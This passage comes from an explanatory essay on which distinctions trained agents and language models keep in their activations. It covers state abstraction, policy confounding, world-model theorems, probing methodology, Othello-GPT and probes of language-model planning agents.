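| Next observation | 1, 2 / 3 / 5 | yes | 6 | 2.50 |

The bit counts are for eight equally likely states. The third network must keep colour, which never affects the reward, because the next sensor reading includes it. But that network can merge squares 1 and 2, while the value network must keep them separate. From either square, a step left ends beside the left end wall and a step right ends away from both end walls. To predict two steps ahead, the third network would have to separate the squares, because going right and then left ends beside the wall from square 1 but not from square 2.

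Larger models have the same weakness. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) used random walks through rooms where many positions look alike. Standard sequence models predicted the next observation almost perfectly but failed to find short routes. A modified transformer (transformers are the networks behind most language models) trained to predict only one step ahead found a better route than the fallback in just 7% of problems. Versions trained to predict several steps ahead consistently solved the problems when paired with an external route-finder.

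A prediction target can also leave out most of what is visible. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of predicting whether a drawer will open, which requires information about the latch but not about the drawer's texture. Designers of planning systems choose how much to leave out. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), some systems learn to reconstruct whole images, while others, such as the game-playing program MuZero, keep only the quantities needed for planning.

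Many agents have an action output (the actor) and a value output (the critic) that are trained together, often on shared layers. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the two need different information, using the example of an assembly-line inspector who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The actor only needs to tell good parts from defective ones. A perfect inspector earns the same reward for every part, so the value depends on how many parts are left. The critic has to track that number, but the actor doesn't need it.

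They then trained agents on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, and compared sharing layers between the actor and critic with giving each its own. The separate actor's activations carried 20% less information than the shared ones about which training level the agent was in, and the separate critic's carried 35% more. Information connecting activations at one moment to those at the next fell by 96% in the actor and rose by 324% in the critic. But the actor's information about value rose by 37%, almost as much as the critic's 41%, which doesn't fit the simple account. Perhaps what determines value in these games, such as a nearby enemy, also determines the best action.

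How a network learns values also affects what it distinguishes. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, which means that each target includes the network's own estimate for the next state. If all estimates in the corridor start at zero, the first targets for stepping right from squares 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1, while the final values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The network therefore has to separate squares 2 and 3 much more sharply early in training than at the end.

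*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) found that this kind of training discourages generalisation between states. On tasks with frequent rewards, the trained networks generalised less than networks that learned by adjusting their policy directly, and even less than untrained ones. Lyle's thesis attributes this weaker generalisation to the unstructured targets early in training. Training another network to copy the finished policy improved performance in new environments, which suggests that some of the fine distinctions were a side effect of learning that the policy didn't need.

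### Why unused detail survives

The toy corridor network described earlier has an activation c for wall colour, and the weight from c to the score for "right" is zero. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂c = (∂loss/∂score) × (weight from c to score) = 0.

The weights that compute c therefore receive no gradient, and the network keeps detecting colour. If the outgoing weight started at a nonzero value and colour caused mistakes, the simplest fix would be to shrink that one weight. The gradient reaching the weights that compute c would then shrink towards zero as well.

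An action-only loss therefore allows later layers to drop colour without forcing earlier ones to do the same. Detail in the early layers is also useful because later layers depend on their output. For example, the weights that detect an end wall in an image may respond to contrasts in colour.

Even the last hidden layer can vary in many ways that don't affect the agent's behaviour. In Liu and Borisyuk's maze network, 64 activations determine four action scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so only three differences between scores matter. If the scores are weighted sums of the activations, the activations can vary along at least 61 of 64 independent directions without changing those probabilities.

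Some training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Over time this should erase weights that only detect colour. Weight decay is less effective when the same weights also detect something useful, because the loss keeps restoring them.

Experiments on image networks show this partial removal. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) trained classifiers to report one property of an image while others varied independently. The irrelevant properties became harder to decode than in an untrained network, but accuracy stayed above chance (one in seven). Accuracy also fell from layer to layer in the untrained network, so a decline with depth doesn't by itself show that training removed information. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) trained a network to report a target's direction and found that information about distracting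 features rose and then fell with depth. The suppression was again incomplete, as one would expect, since the distracting features still affected the network's responses. Recurrent agents can also lose irrelevant information during training.

### Agents that must serve many goals

An agent can ignore much of its world if it has a single goal, but not if it has a wide enough range of goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for agents that take a goal as input. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

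A simple goal is to reach some set of states, or take some action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and the depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, any one of which is enough. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent),

where δ is the largest allowed shortfall. The theorem says that anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can estimate every transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a leads from state s to s′. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate,

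|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose runs in the corridor never end, and a step right from square 2 works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent can meet its goal in two ways. It can press "left" first and then have at most r of its next ten attempts to step right from square 2 work, or it can press "right" first and then have more than r of them work. Its first press shows which option it favours. The chance that at most six attempts work is 35%, and the chance that at most seven work is 62%. As r increases, a perfect agent therefore switches to the first option at r = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 for the probability that a step works.

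With δ = 0.1, the bound on the error for this step is 0.23 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 100 is 0.015, so the theorem allows an agent to treat the transition as impossible and still meet the requirement.

It also does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next step. To reach square 3 from square 2, such an agent needs to know only that moving right is the better choice, and it acts the same whether that move works 70% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can use such an agent's choices to put useful limits on the transition probabilities.

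Under the theorem, the agent must make fine distinctions because goals can refer to any state. If the corridor's colours changed over time and some goals said "reach a red square", the agent would have to track colour. If goals referred only to squares and never to their colours, it could treat all colours alike and still succeed every time. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a weaker result for a fixed set of tasks, where competence implies only a partial model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents don't perform equally well on all goals, and gives a separate guarantee for each transition.

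We also can't predict from this result what a probe will find. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices and note that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan. The world's transition probabilities are fixed, so the network could store them in its weights without representing them in its activations at any given moment.

Their experiment used a random world with 20 states and five actions. They made the agents more competent by training them on longer stretches of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which made the formal bound useless, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals. Recovering a model therefore seems to work even without a useful bound, at least in a world this small.

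*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The either-or method needs this limit because an agent that flips a coin between the options gets at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

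The theorem still holds when the agent can't see the full state, but this is less informative than it sounds because the goals refer to true states and set no time limit. After its first choice, the best agent can wander at random and may succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Most trained agents are closer to this second case, since their training signal usually depends on what they can detect.

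### Habits that hide a missing distinction

An agent's behaviour affects which distinctions its training rewards. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes policy confounding, in which following one policy makes two properties occur together so reliably that the agent can ignore one of them.

In the main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it apparently has to remember the colour all the way to the goal.

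Now suppose the agent has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. Its location then reveals the signal:

- If the agent moves at random and the signals are equally likely, knowing the signal adds one bit to what its location reveals.
- If the agent follows its habit, knowing the signal adds nothing, because the agent is on the upper path only after green.

The agent can therefore merge "lower path after green" with "lower path after purple" without losing reward, since "lower path after green" never occurs. This merge meets the dynamics-preserving condition for every state and action that the habit produces, but not for the whole maze. If the agent starts after a green signal and slips from the upper path to the lower one, it will walk to the purple goal and get −1.

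Suau and colleagues trained agents in the normal maze and tested them in one with a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. They compared PPO, which learns from experience gathered with its current policy, with DQN, a form of Q-learning that also reuses stored experience from earlier policies. In this maze and two others, PPO's test performance improved at first, then declined once the agent settled on a route, while DQN continued to perform optimally. When they cut DQN's store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, its performance also declined in the icy maze unless it kept exploring. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented its decline in the icy maze, but random actions weren't enough in another maze.

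This evidence comes from small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic settings. Earlier studies had reported agents that judged where they were from timers, their own posture or their previous actions, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) classifies several of these results as policy confounding. In policy confounding, the agent's own behavior creates the misleading correlation, whereas a well-known coin-collecting agent was misled by training levels that always had the coin in the same place.

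Habits don't always make groupings coarser. Suau and colleagues show that the smallest representation sufficient for one policy can include variables that no minimal representation of the whole task needs. For example, an agent might keep a step counter and lose the information the counter replaced. Habits can also make probe results misleading. The maze agent's location perfectly predicts the signal on its usual routes, so a probe could recover the signal from activations that encode only location.

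### Starting weights and pretraining

Networks also carry details that their current training doesn't require. Random weights usually preserve differences between inputs, which is why researchers can decode so many properties from untrained networks. Pretraining adds distinctions that helped with an earlier task. A language model learns to predict text before anyone trains it to act, so it may already have information about tone or spelling that its new task never uses. Later training starts from those weights, and the gradient does little to remove information that doesn't hurt performance.

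Training data can shape a language model's map, and an earlier method can persist through further training. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) shows both by comparing three versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, trained on four-by-four grids. Each grid's 16 squares had new two-letter names, so the model had to work out the layout from the walk in its input. The first model learned to continue random walks. The second received a walk that visited every square once and learned to give the shortest path between two squares. The third was the shortest-path model after further training on random walks.

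| | Random-walk model | Shortest-path model | Shortest-path model retrained with random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | up to 120 steps | 16 squares, each once | 10–50 steps |
| Trained output | next direction and square | shortest path | shortest path |
| Accuracy on the usual grid size | over 96% after 30 steps | 100% | over 97% |
| Accuracy on a five-by-five grid | 98.3% of next steps | 3.6% of edge-to-edge paths | 78% of edge-to-edge paths, 42.2% overall |
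| Main pattern in activations | clear grid by layer 7 | mirror-image squares alike | noisy grid, then columns |
| Needs earlier direction words | before layer 8 on longer loops | in all layers | in all layers |

Only the random-walk model formed a clear map. A linear probe for a square's coordinates had an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.15 at layer 1 and 0.93 at layer 8. The directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles, as on a real map.

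Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether the model could complete a loop back to its starting square using this map alone. They erased the activations for all earlier direction words at the input to one layer at a time. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this at early layers but jumped to 100% from layer 8 onwards, apparently because the model had by then stored the layout elsewhere. On two-step there-and-back loops, accuracy recovered fully by layer 2, which suggests that the model uses a simpler rule to reverse the last move. In both shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually.

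A second intervention copied the first layer's output for a direction word from one walk into another. In 97.4% of trials, the model predicted the square in the copied direction from its current position. In 2.2%, it predicted the square from the original walk. So the first layer mostly supplies a general instruction such as "go north", which later layers can apply anywhere.

The random-walk model's last two layers grouped squares by the moves available from them. Each corner had its own cluster, edge squares shared a cluster if they allowed the same moves, and the four central squares formed one. That reduces 16 squares to nine groups, which is all the model needs to predict the next direction on a random walk. The clusters come from the largest patterns of variation, so these layers may still encode exact position in smaller ones. The shortest-path model must also have had some way to tell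 apart the mirror-image squares that looked alike in its activations, because it solved its task perfectly.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploratory data encourages maps and goal-directed data encourages narrower methods. The comparison is suggestive, but the random-walk and shortest-path models differed in more than their data. The random-walk model's loss covered the whole walk, while the loss for the shortest-path models covered only the answer. The erasure tests also used loops for the random-walk model and shortest paths for the others. Only the two shortest-path models had the same kind of output, and between those two, random walks improved generalisation without removing the dependence on direction words. This might show how persistent a learned method is, but the extra training used a tenth of the original learning rate, which would also make large changes less likely.

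Evidence from a much larger area also suggests that training on random walks can give a model an internal map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan and reconstructed street maps from their outputs. The maps looked little like the real one, even for the model trained on random walks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later examined the random-walk model's activations and found a largely accurate map. At one layer, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also shifted the model's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move then reached the destination in at least one test.

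The model's illegal turns were traced mainly to interference between thousands of overlapping intersection features. Intersections that allowed the same turns had similar activations, so confusing them often did no immediate harm. The model therefore kept individual intersections distinct while also grouping them by the turns they allowed.

### Where the pressures conflict

In an agent that learns actions from scratch, these mechanisms should leave irrelevant detail readable in early layers and fainter, though not necessarily absent, in later ones. Training the agent to predict future images as well should strengthen visible detail in the layers that make the prediction. Training it on a wider range of goals should strengthen the details those goals refer to. Once the agent settles into a routine, distinctions that matter only off its usual route should weaken, unless random actions or old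 experience keep off-route situations in the training data.

More training can therefore make an agent's distinctions finer or coarser. An agent may develop finer groupings while it explores and coarser ones after it has found a good policy. Probing only the finished network can't show whether the agent never learned a distinction or learned it and then lost it, but probing copies saved at different stages of training could.

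Policy confounding is consistent with the theorem on general agents, because the theorem assumes competence on goals that would expose the missing distinction. An agent that takes the wrong turn after slipping on ice is not competent at goals such as "slip onto the other path, then reach the green goal". Training on many goals should protect against bad habits only if some of those goals take the agent off its usual routes.

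Two differences could explain the GPT-2 results. Models trained on shortest paths learn a different output, and their experience is much less varied. To separate these explanations, researchers could train four models, one for each combination of walk and output, with the same loss coverage and learning rate. If output is the main cause, models that predict the next step should form maps from either kind of walk. If varied experience matters more, models trained on random walks should form maps whichever output they learn.

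Irrelevant detail in a pretrained agent may also be left over from pretraining, or the new training may have strengthened it. Comparing the agent with the same network before it learned the task can help show which happened. If wall colour was just as easy to read before, it's probably left over. If it became easier to read, the new training strengthened it, though perhaps only as a by-product of learning to find walls.

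## How a probe works and what can make it mislead

To find out whether wall colour became easier to read during training, a researcher needs a measure of readability. The usual one is the accuracy of a probe, which takes five steps to obtain:

1. Run the agent through many episodes and save one layer's activations at every step.
2. Label each saved step with the property of interest, such as "red" or "blue".
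3. Set some whole episodes aside, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations in the others. The agent's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the episodes set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what a probe could score without anything the agent learned.

Setting aside whole episodes for testing matters because steps from the same episode resemble each other. Wall colour stays constant throughout an episode, so if the early steps were in the training data and the later ones in the test data, a probe could predict the colour from some incidental detail that identifies the episode.

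### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then picks the label with the highest score. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers between the activations and the scores.

If a linear probe succeeds, the property is in a form that the agent's next layer could use directly, because each node there, like the probe, starts by taking a weighted sum. Success with a non-linear probe is weaker evidence of this, since the probe may have done much of the computation itself. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text, given unlimited effort to decode it. They treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property.

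In practice, linear probes and probes with a hidden layer often score alike. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, a language model that computes a list of activations for each word in a sentence. A linear probe identified each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 97.2% accuracy, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. On a harder task, finding which other word each word grammatically depends on, a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%. That gain could mean that ELMo encodes some grammar non-linearly, or that the larger probe learned some grammar itself. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for weighing accuracy against the probe's complexity, because a researcher who considers only one of them can easily get a flattering result.

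### Chance and untrained networks

A probe's accuracy means little until we know what it could score by guessing. In the ten-state example, always answering "2" gives the right V\* 80% of the time. A simple correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the accuracy of guessing and the ceiling is the best possible accuracy. A probe that is right 90% of the time then scores (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement.

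The baseline for a probe's accuracy can also come from an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones but kept its word-level input. A linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% on the untrained layers, 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. Training those layers therefore raised the probe's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

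### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe on these labels. No network has a reason to encode such labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They define

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

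The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 nodes to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

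For an agent, the equivalent is to give each state a random label that stays the same on every visit. This control can mislead in a small world. Suppose a layer has ten activations, one for each of the ten states, and each is 1 in its own state and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then learn any set of labels, so selectivity is zero even for a property that the layer encodes perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive. The accuracy on random labels is still useful, because it shows how distinctly the layer represents individual states. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo's second layer was more selective than its first (31.4 against 26.0) because word identity was harder to read from the second layer.

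Other researchers have criticised the method more broadly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting fixed random labels is a fairly trivial memorising task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.48% on random labels. This made the probe look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the network's activations contribute nothing to success on random labels.

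Control labels can also target a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a language model's chain of reasoning would restore a correct answer when copied elsewhere. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls. The same check would suit probes of agents, since many properties of an episode change predictably with time.

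### What the input already reveals

To test whether the agent's network has made a property easier to read, we can compare a probe on the activations with one on the raw observations. But subtracting the second probe's score from the first's can give the wrong answer, as it does in the five-square corridor.

The sensors identify squares 1 and 5 but can't tell 2 from 3. Suppose one activation in the agent's memory is 1 on square 3 and 0 elsewhere. If the four squares are equally likely, the sensors carry 1.5 bits about the agent's square and the activation carries 0.81. Subtracting the sensors' figure from the activation's gives −0.69 bits, which wrongly suggests that the memory adds nothing to the sensors, when it actually distinguishes square 2 from square 3.

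Hewitt and colleagues' solution, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes:

score = performance(baseline and activations together) − performance(baseline alone).

In the corridor, the sensors alone leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, and the activation removes all of it, so the score is 0.5 bits.

This correction can change conclusions about which layers discard information. With simple subtraction, ELMo's first layer carried 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the word-level input, and its second layer carried 0.16. With conditional probing, they carried 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers, but the information not already available from the input lasted into much deeper layers. An agent's later layers could likewise seem to lose a distinction when they have lost only the information already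 available from its sensors.

### How much effort a probe needs

Two properties can be equally readable in the end even if one takes far more data to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the cost is

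L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum covers all later examples and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label.

Suppose there are 1,000 steps labelled red or blue, and the first ten labels take one bit each to encode. If the probe gives the correct colour a probability of 0.99 after ten examples, each remaining label takes 0.0145 bits and the total is about 24 bits. A probe that stays at chance until it has seen 500 examples can finish with the same accuracy, but its total is about 507 bits.

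In ELMo's word-level layer, a probe predicted randomly assigned parts of speech more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%), but encoding the random labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. The method also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In ELMo's first layer, a part-of-speech probe scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the labels took 192,000 bits to encode with trained weights and 294,000 with random ones. Voita and Titov's other version, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results, and both versions were stable across ten probe designs.

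### Properties the task doesn't need

These safeguards help show that a property is in the activations, but not that it is there because of the agent's goal. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help them. A probe recovered tense from one such network with 82.79% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Probing a network trained on the same number of mixed-tense sentences gave 82.93%.

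Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.07% and 63.75%. Both were still above chance and almost the same, so whether the task required tense made little difference.

Holding tense constant is a slightly odd way to make it irrelevant, because the network's data then contains none of the variation it's supposed to ignore. A second experiment avoided this problem. The task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings. Probes could tell which strings contained a *c* well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer activations. Larger probes didn't consistently do better.

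Finding wall colour in an agent's activations is therefore poor evidence that its goal involves colour. A better test would be to train the same network on two versions of the task, one where colour affects reward and one where it varies without affecting reward, and compare the probes. Failing to find a property can be more informative than finding one, provided the probe could have detected it.

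### Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result for a game-playing network raises a different problem. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from games, without giving it the board or the rules. Most later work uses a version trained on games of random legal moves to predict a legal next move, not necessarily a good one.

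Probes could recover the board from its activations. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the original non-linear probes identified the contents of each square with 88–98% accuracy and the linear ones with only 76–79%, which suggested a non-linear code. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler explanation. The model predicts moves for both players, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. *How High Is 0.6?* measured both kinds of label on the released model:

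| Labels for each square | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is about to move. The linear probe failed because the researchers had chosen labels that no weighted sum of these two yes-or-no facts can produce.

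A floor is important here too, since the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied and who played there. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probe with a board on which no disc ever flips. The linear probe recovered 92% of the possible improvement over this floor, so the model seems to keep track of the flips. With a ceiling of 100%, that result implies a floor of roughly 82%.

Researchers also edited the activations so that a probe would decode a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This worked even for some boards that can't occur in legal play. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that edits along the linear probe's directions changed the model's behaviour too. So the model appears to use the board it encodes.

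Even so, the result doesn't show which partition the model tends to learn. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that most of the board can be worked out from the full set of legal moves. If so, the coarsest partition the task permits is almost as fine as the complete state, and a probe for the board would succeed on any model that predicts legal moves well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report evidence of the board layout in seven language models, but testing more models on the same task doesn't answer this objection.

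The argument is weaker late in the game. With one empty square left, the legal moves show only whether a disc can be played there, while each of the 63 discs on the board could be either colour. If the activations encoded only the legal moves for the last ten turns, about a sixth of the game, a probe would have to guess most of the colours in those turns and could hardly average 98.6%. The model therefore seems to keep more detail than its final answer contains.

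But that detail may still help with the task, because the model apparently works out the board first and then uses it to find the legal moves. A better test would compare boards that have the same legal moves but different discs, especially in layers after the model has computed the moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) provides some of the tools for this test, with separate linear probes for the board and for whether a move is legal, both at layer 5.

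### Labels that come apart

A probe for a fine partition can score well on a layer that encodes only coarser information. In the ten-state example, suppose a layer encodes only the Q\*-preserving groups. A probe trained to name the state, ignoring colour, identifies s3, s4 and s5 correctly but has to guess between s1 and s2. Its accuracy is 80%, compared with 20% by chance. This looks like good evidence that the layer encodes the dynamics-preserving partition, but the layer does not distinguish s1 from s2, which is the only difference between that partition and the Q\*-preserving one. If the layer encoded only the two policy-preserving groups, the probe could still reach 40%.

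Let F be the fine label and C the coarse one. The uncertainty about F that remains once C is known is

H(F | C) = H(F) − H(C),

because each fine group lies inside one coarse group. For the dynamics-preserving and Q\*-preserving partitions, this is 2.32 − 1.92 = 0.40 bits. If it were zero, every network that encoded C would also pass a probe for F.

A task can therefore distinguish two levels only if H(F | C) is well above zero in the situations the agent meets. The probe should also be scored within the coarse groups. Among s1 and s2 alone, the probe above would get 50%, which is chance. Conditional probing with C as the baseline does the same. Li, Cao and Cheung likewise require the abstract states at different levels to differ, and designed RePlace, a text-based planning task, to meet this requirement.

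### Choosing what to probe for

A game can have hundreds of properties that someone could label. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes a way to choose among them. The method is meant for building understandable agents that act on a short list of yes-or-no concepts, but researchers can also use its criterion to find labels for probes.

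A set of concepts puts two states in the same group if all its answers are the same for both. Raman and colleagues measure how much a merger matters by

D(s, s′) = the largest |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all actions a,

with Q taken from a well-trained policy. The abstraction error ε is the largest D between any two states in the same group. When Q is Q\*, this is the approximate Q\* condition from earlier, and the agent's loss in value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

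Their example has four states in a loop, where states 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step and the other two give none. The agent can stay or move either way. A concept that tracks whether the state's number is even allows perfect play, with an average value of 9.5. A concept that tracks whether it's divisible by 3 merges states 1, 2 and 4, and the average falls to 9.1. These figures match γ = 0.9, for which the second concept has ε = 1.9. The bound then allows a loss of up to 380, though no policy can have a value above 10.

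Finding the best k concepts from a bank of K is NP-hard. Decision-Relevant Selection, or DRS, gives the problem to a standard optimisation program:

- Choose at most k concepts.
- Count a pair of states as separated only if at least one chosen concept differs between them.
- Minimise the sum of D over all pairs that remain together.
- Separate at least a share ρ of the pairs with different best actions.
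- Separate pairs with a larger D before pairs with a smaller one.

Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible ε when ρ = 0 and the last rule is applied. Their experiments use ρ = 0.75 and drop the last rule because it was too strict in practice, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

The difference matters in the ten-state example. Suppose k = 1 and the candidates are wall colour, "L is best" and "the best action pays 5". The D values of the pairs they leave unseparated add up to 44, 44 and 32, respectively. Wall colour does as well as "L is best" because it separates many pairs that happen to differ in other ways. Without the rule about best actions, DRS would choose the third concept, and the agent would press the wrong button in s5. Setting ρ = 0.75 corrects the choice, since only "L is best" separates enough pairs with different best actions. But two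 unrelated coin-flip properties would together separate 75% of those pairs, so with k = 2 irrelevant details could satisfy even this rule.

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in four games and a simulator of blood-sugar control, using it to choose a quarter of the available concepts each time. They trained new agents on the chosen concepts and compared them with agents trained on concepts chosen at random or by two simple rankings. When the concepts were detected perfectly, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole (a pole-balancing task), 28% in MiniGrid (a grid world with a key and a door), 5% in Boxing and 44% in the blood-sugar simulator, but did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid it chose 11 of 44 concepts, including three of the four for the direction the agent faces, which the simple rankings missed.

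These results come from new agents that could see only the chosen concepts, so they don't show that an ordinary agent encodes the same ones. Researchers using probes can best treat the chosen concepts as predictions about what the goal requires, and can use rejected ones, such as wall colour, to test whether an agent encodes detail the goal doesn't require. DRS also gives no reason to separate s1 from s2, because their action-values are equal. To test whether an agent tracks the dynamics of its world, researchers have to add a label for those dynamics by hand.

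## Two language-model agents probed for the detail they keep

A language model that acts in an environment can receive its situation as text, so researchers can list every fact about a state and test which ones the activations encode. Li, Cao and Cheung, whose objection to the Othello result came up earlier, ran this test with separate labels for each level of partition. Arghal and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead decoded a whole map from an agent's activations. Both studies found that the agent's internal description was coarse, but in different senses.

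### Moving objects between containers

In RePlace, a task that Li, Cao and Cheung designed, an agent stands beside one of several containers in a row and has to rearrange the objects in them. It can step left or right, grab an object from the container beside it, or put down an object it's holding. An action earns a reward of r if it leaves an object where the goal requires and −r if it doesn't. Breaking a rule, for example by grabbing something out of reach, brings a larger penalty. The model receives the starting arrangement, the desired one and any actions taken so far, then writes out the remaining actions. It never receives an updated description, so it has to work out the current state itself.

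In the paper's example, the agent has just moved left to Basket A, the second of five containers. It must end up holding the letter from Basket A and the key from Bucket A, one step to the left. It must also take the beer from Basket B, one step to the right, and put it in Crate A, one step further on. Each level of partition keeps different facts about this state:

- **Full state:** everything, including the containers' names.
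- **Dynamics-preserving:** the agent's position, what it holds and what each container holds, both now and in the desired arrangement. The names drop out because no action affects them.
- **Q\*-preserving:** the agent's position, what it holds, what is within reach, the next object to handle, and the containers to visit in order, written as 0, −1, +1, +2 relative to the agent.
- **Policy-preserving:** the next object (the letter) and where it is (in the container beside the agent).

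The example has two optimal first actions, since the agent could also fetch the key first and take the letter on the way back. The labels record only one of these plans. A model trained on worked solutions may learn to order its actions as those solutions do, so a probe for "next object" partly tests whether the model imitates them.

### Planning before and after fine-tuning

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak by current standards. Li, Cao and Cheung first gave each one two worked examples in its input, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 10,000 problems with solutions. They used two versions of the task. Gripper has containers in a row, and Cook has ingredients in six rooms arranged two by three. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the model reached the desired arrangement.

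| Model | Gripper, before | Gripper, after | Cook, before | Cook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 3.83 | 87.20 | 2.27 | 64.86 |
| Llama2-13b | 3.07 | 88.30 | 1.70 | 85.11 |
| Mistral-7b | 2.12 | 92.15 | 1.95 | 85.91 |
| Llama3-8b | 10.36 | 89.14 | 2.26 | 86.61 |

After fine-tuning, Llama2-13b also found a shortest plan in 84% of Gripper problems. The best model without fine-tuning, Phi3-17b, succeeded in 18.78%.

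### How the probes worked

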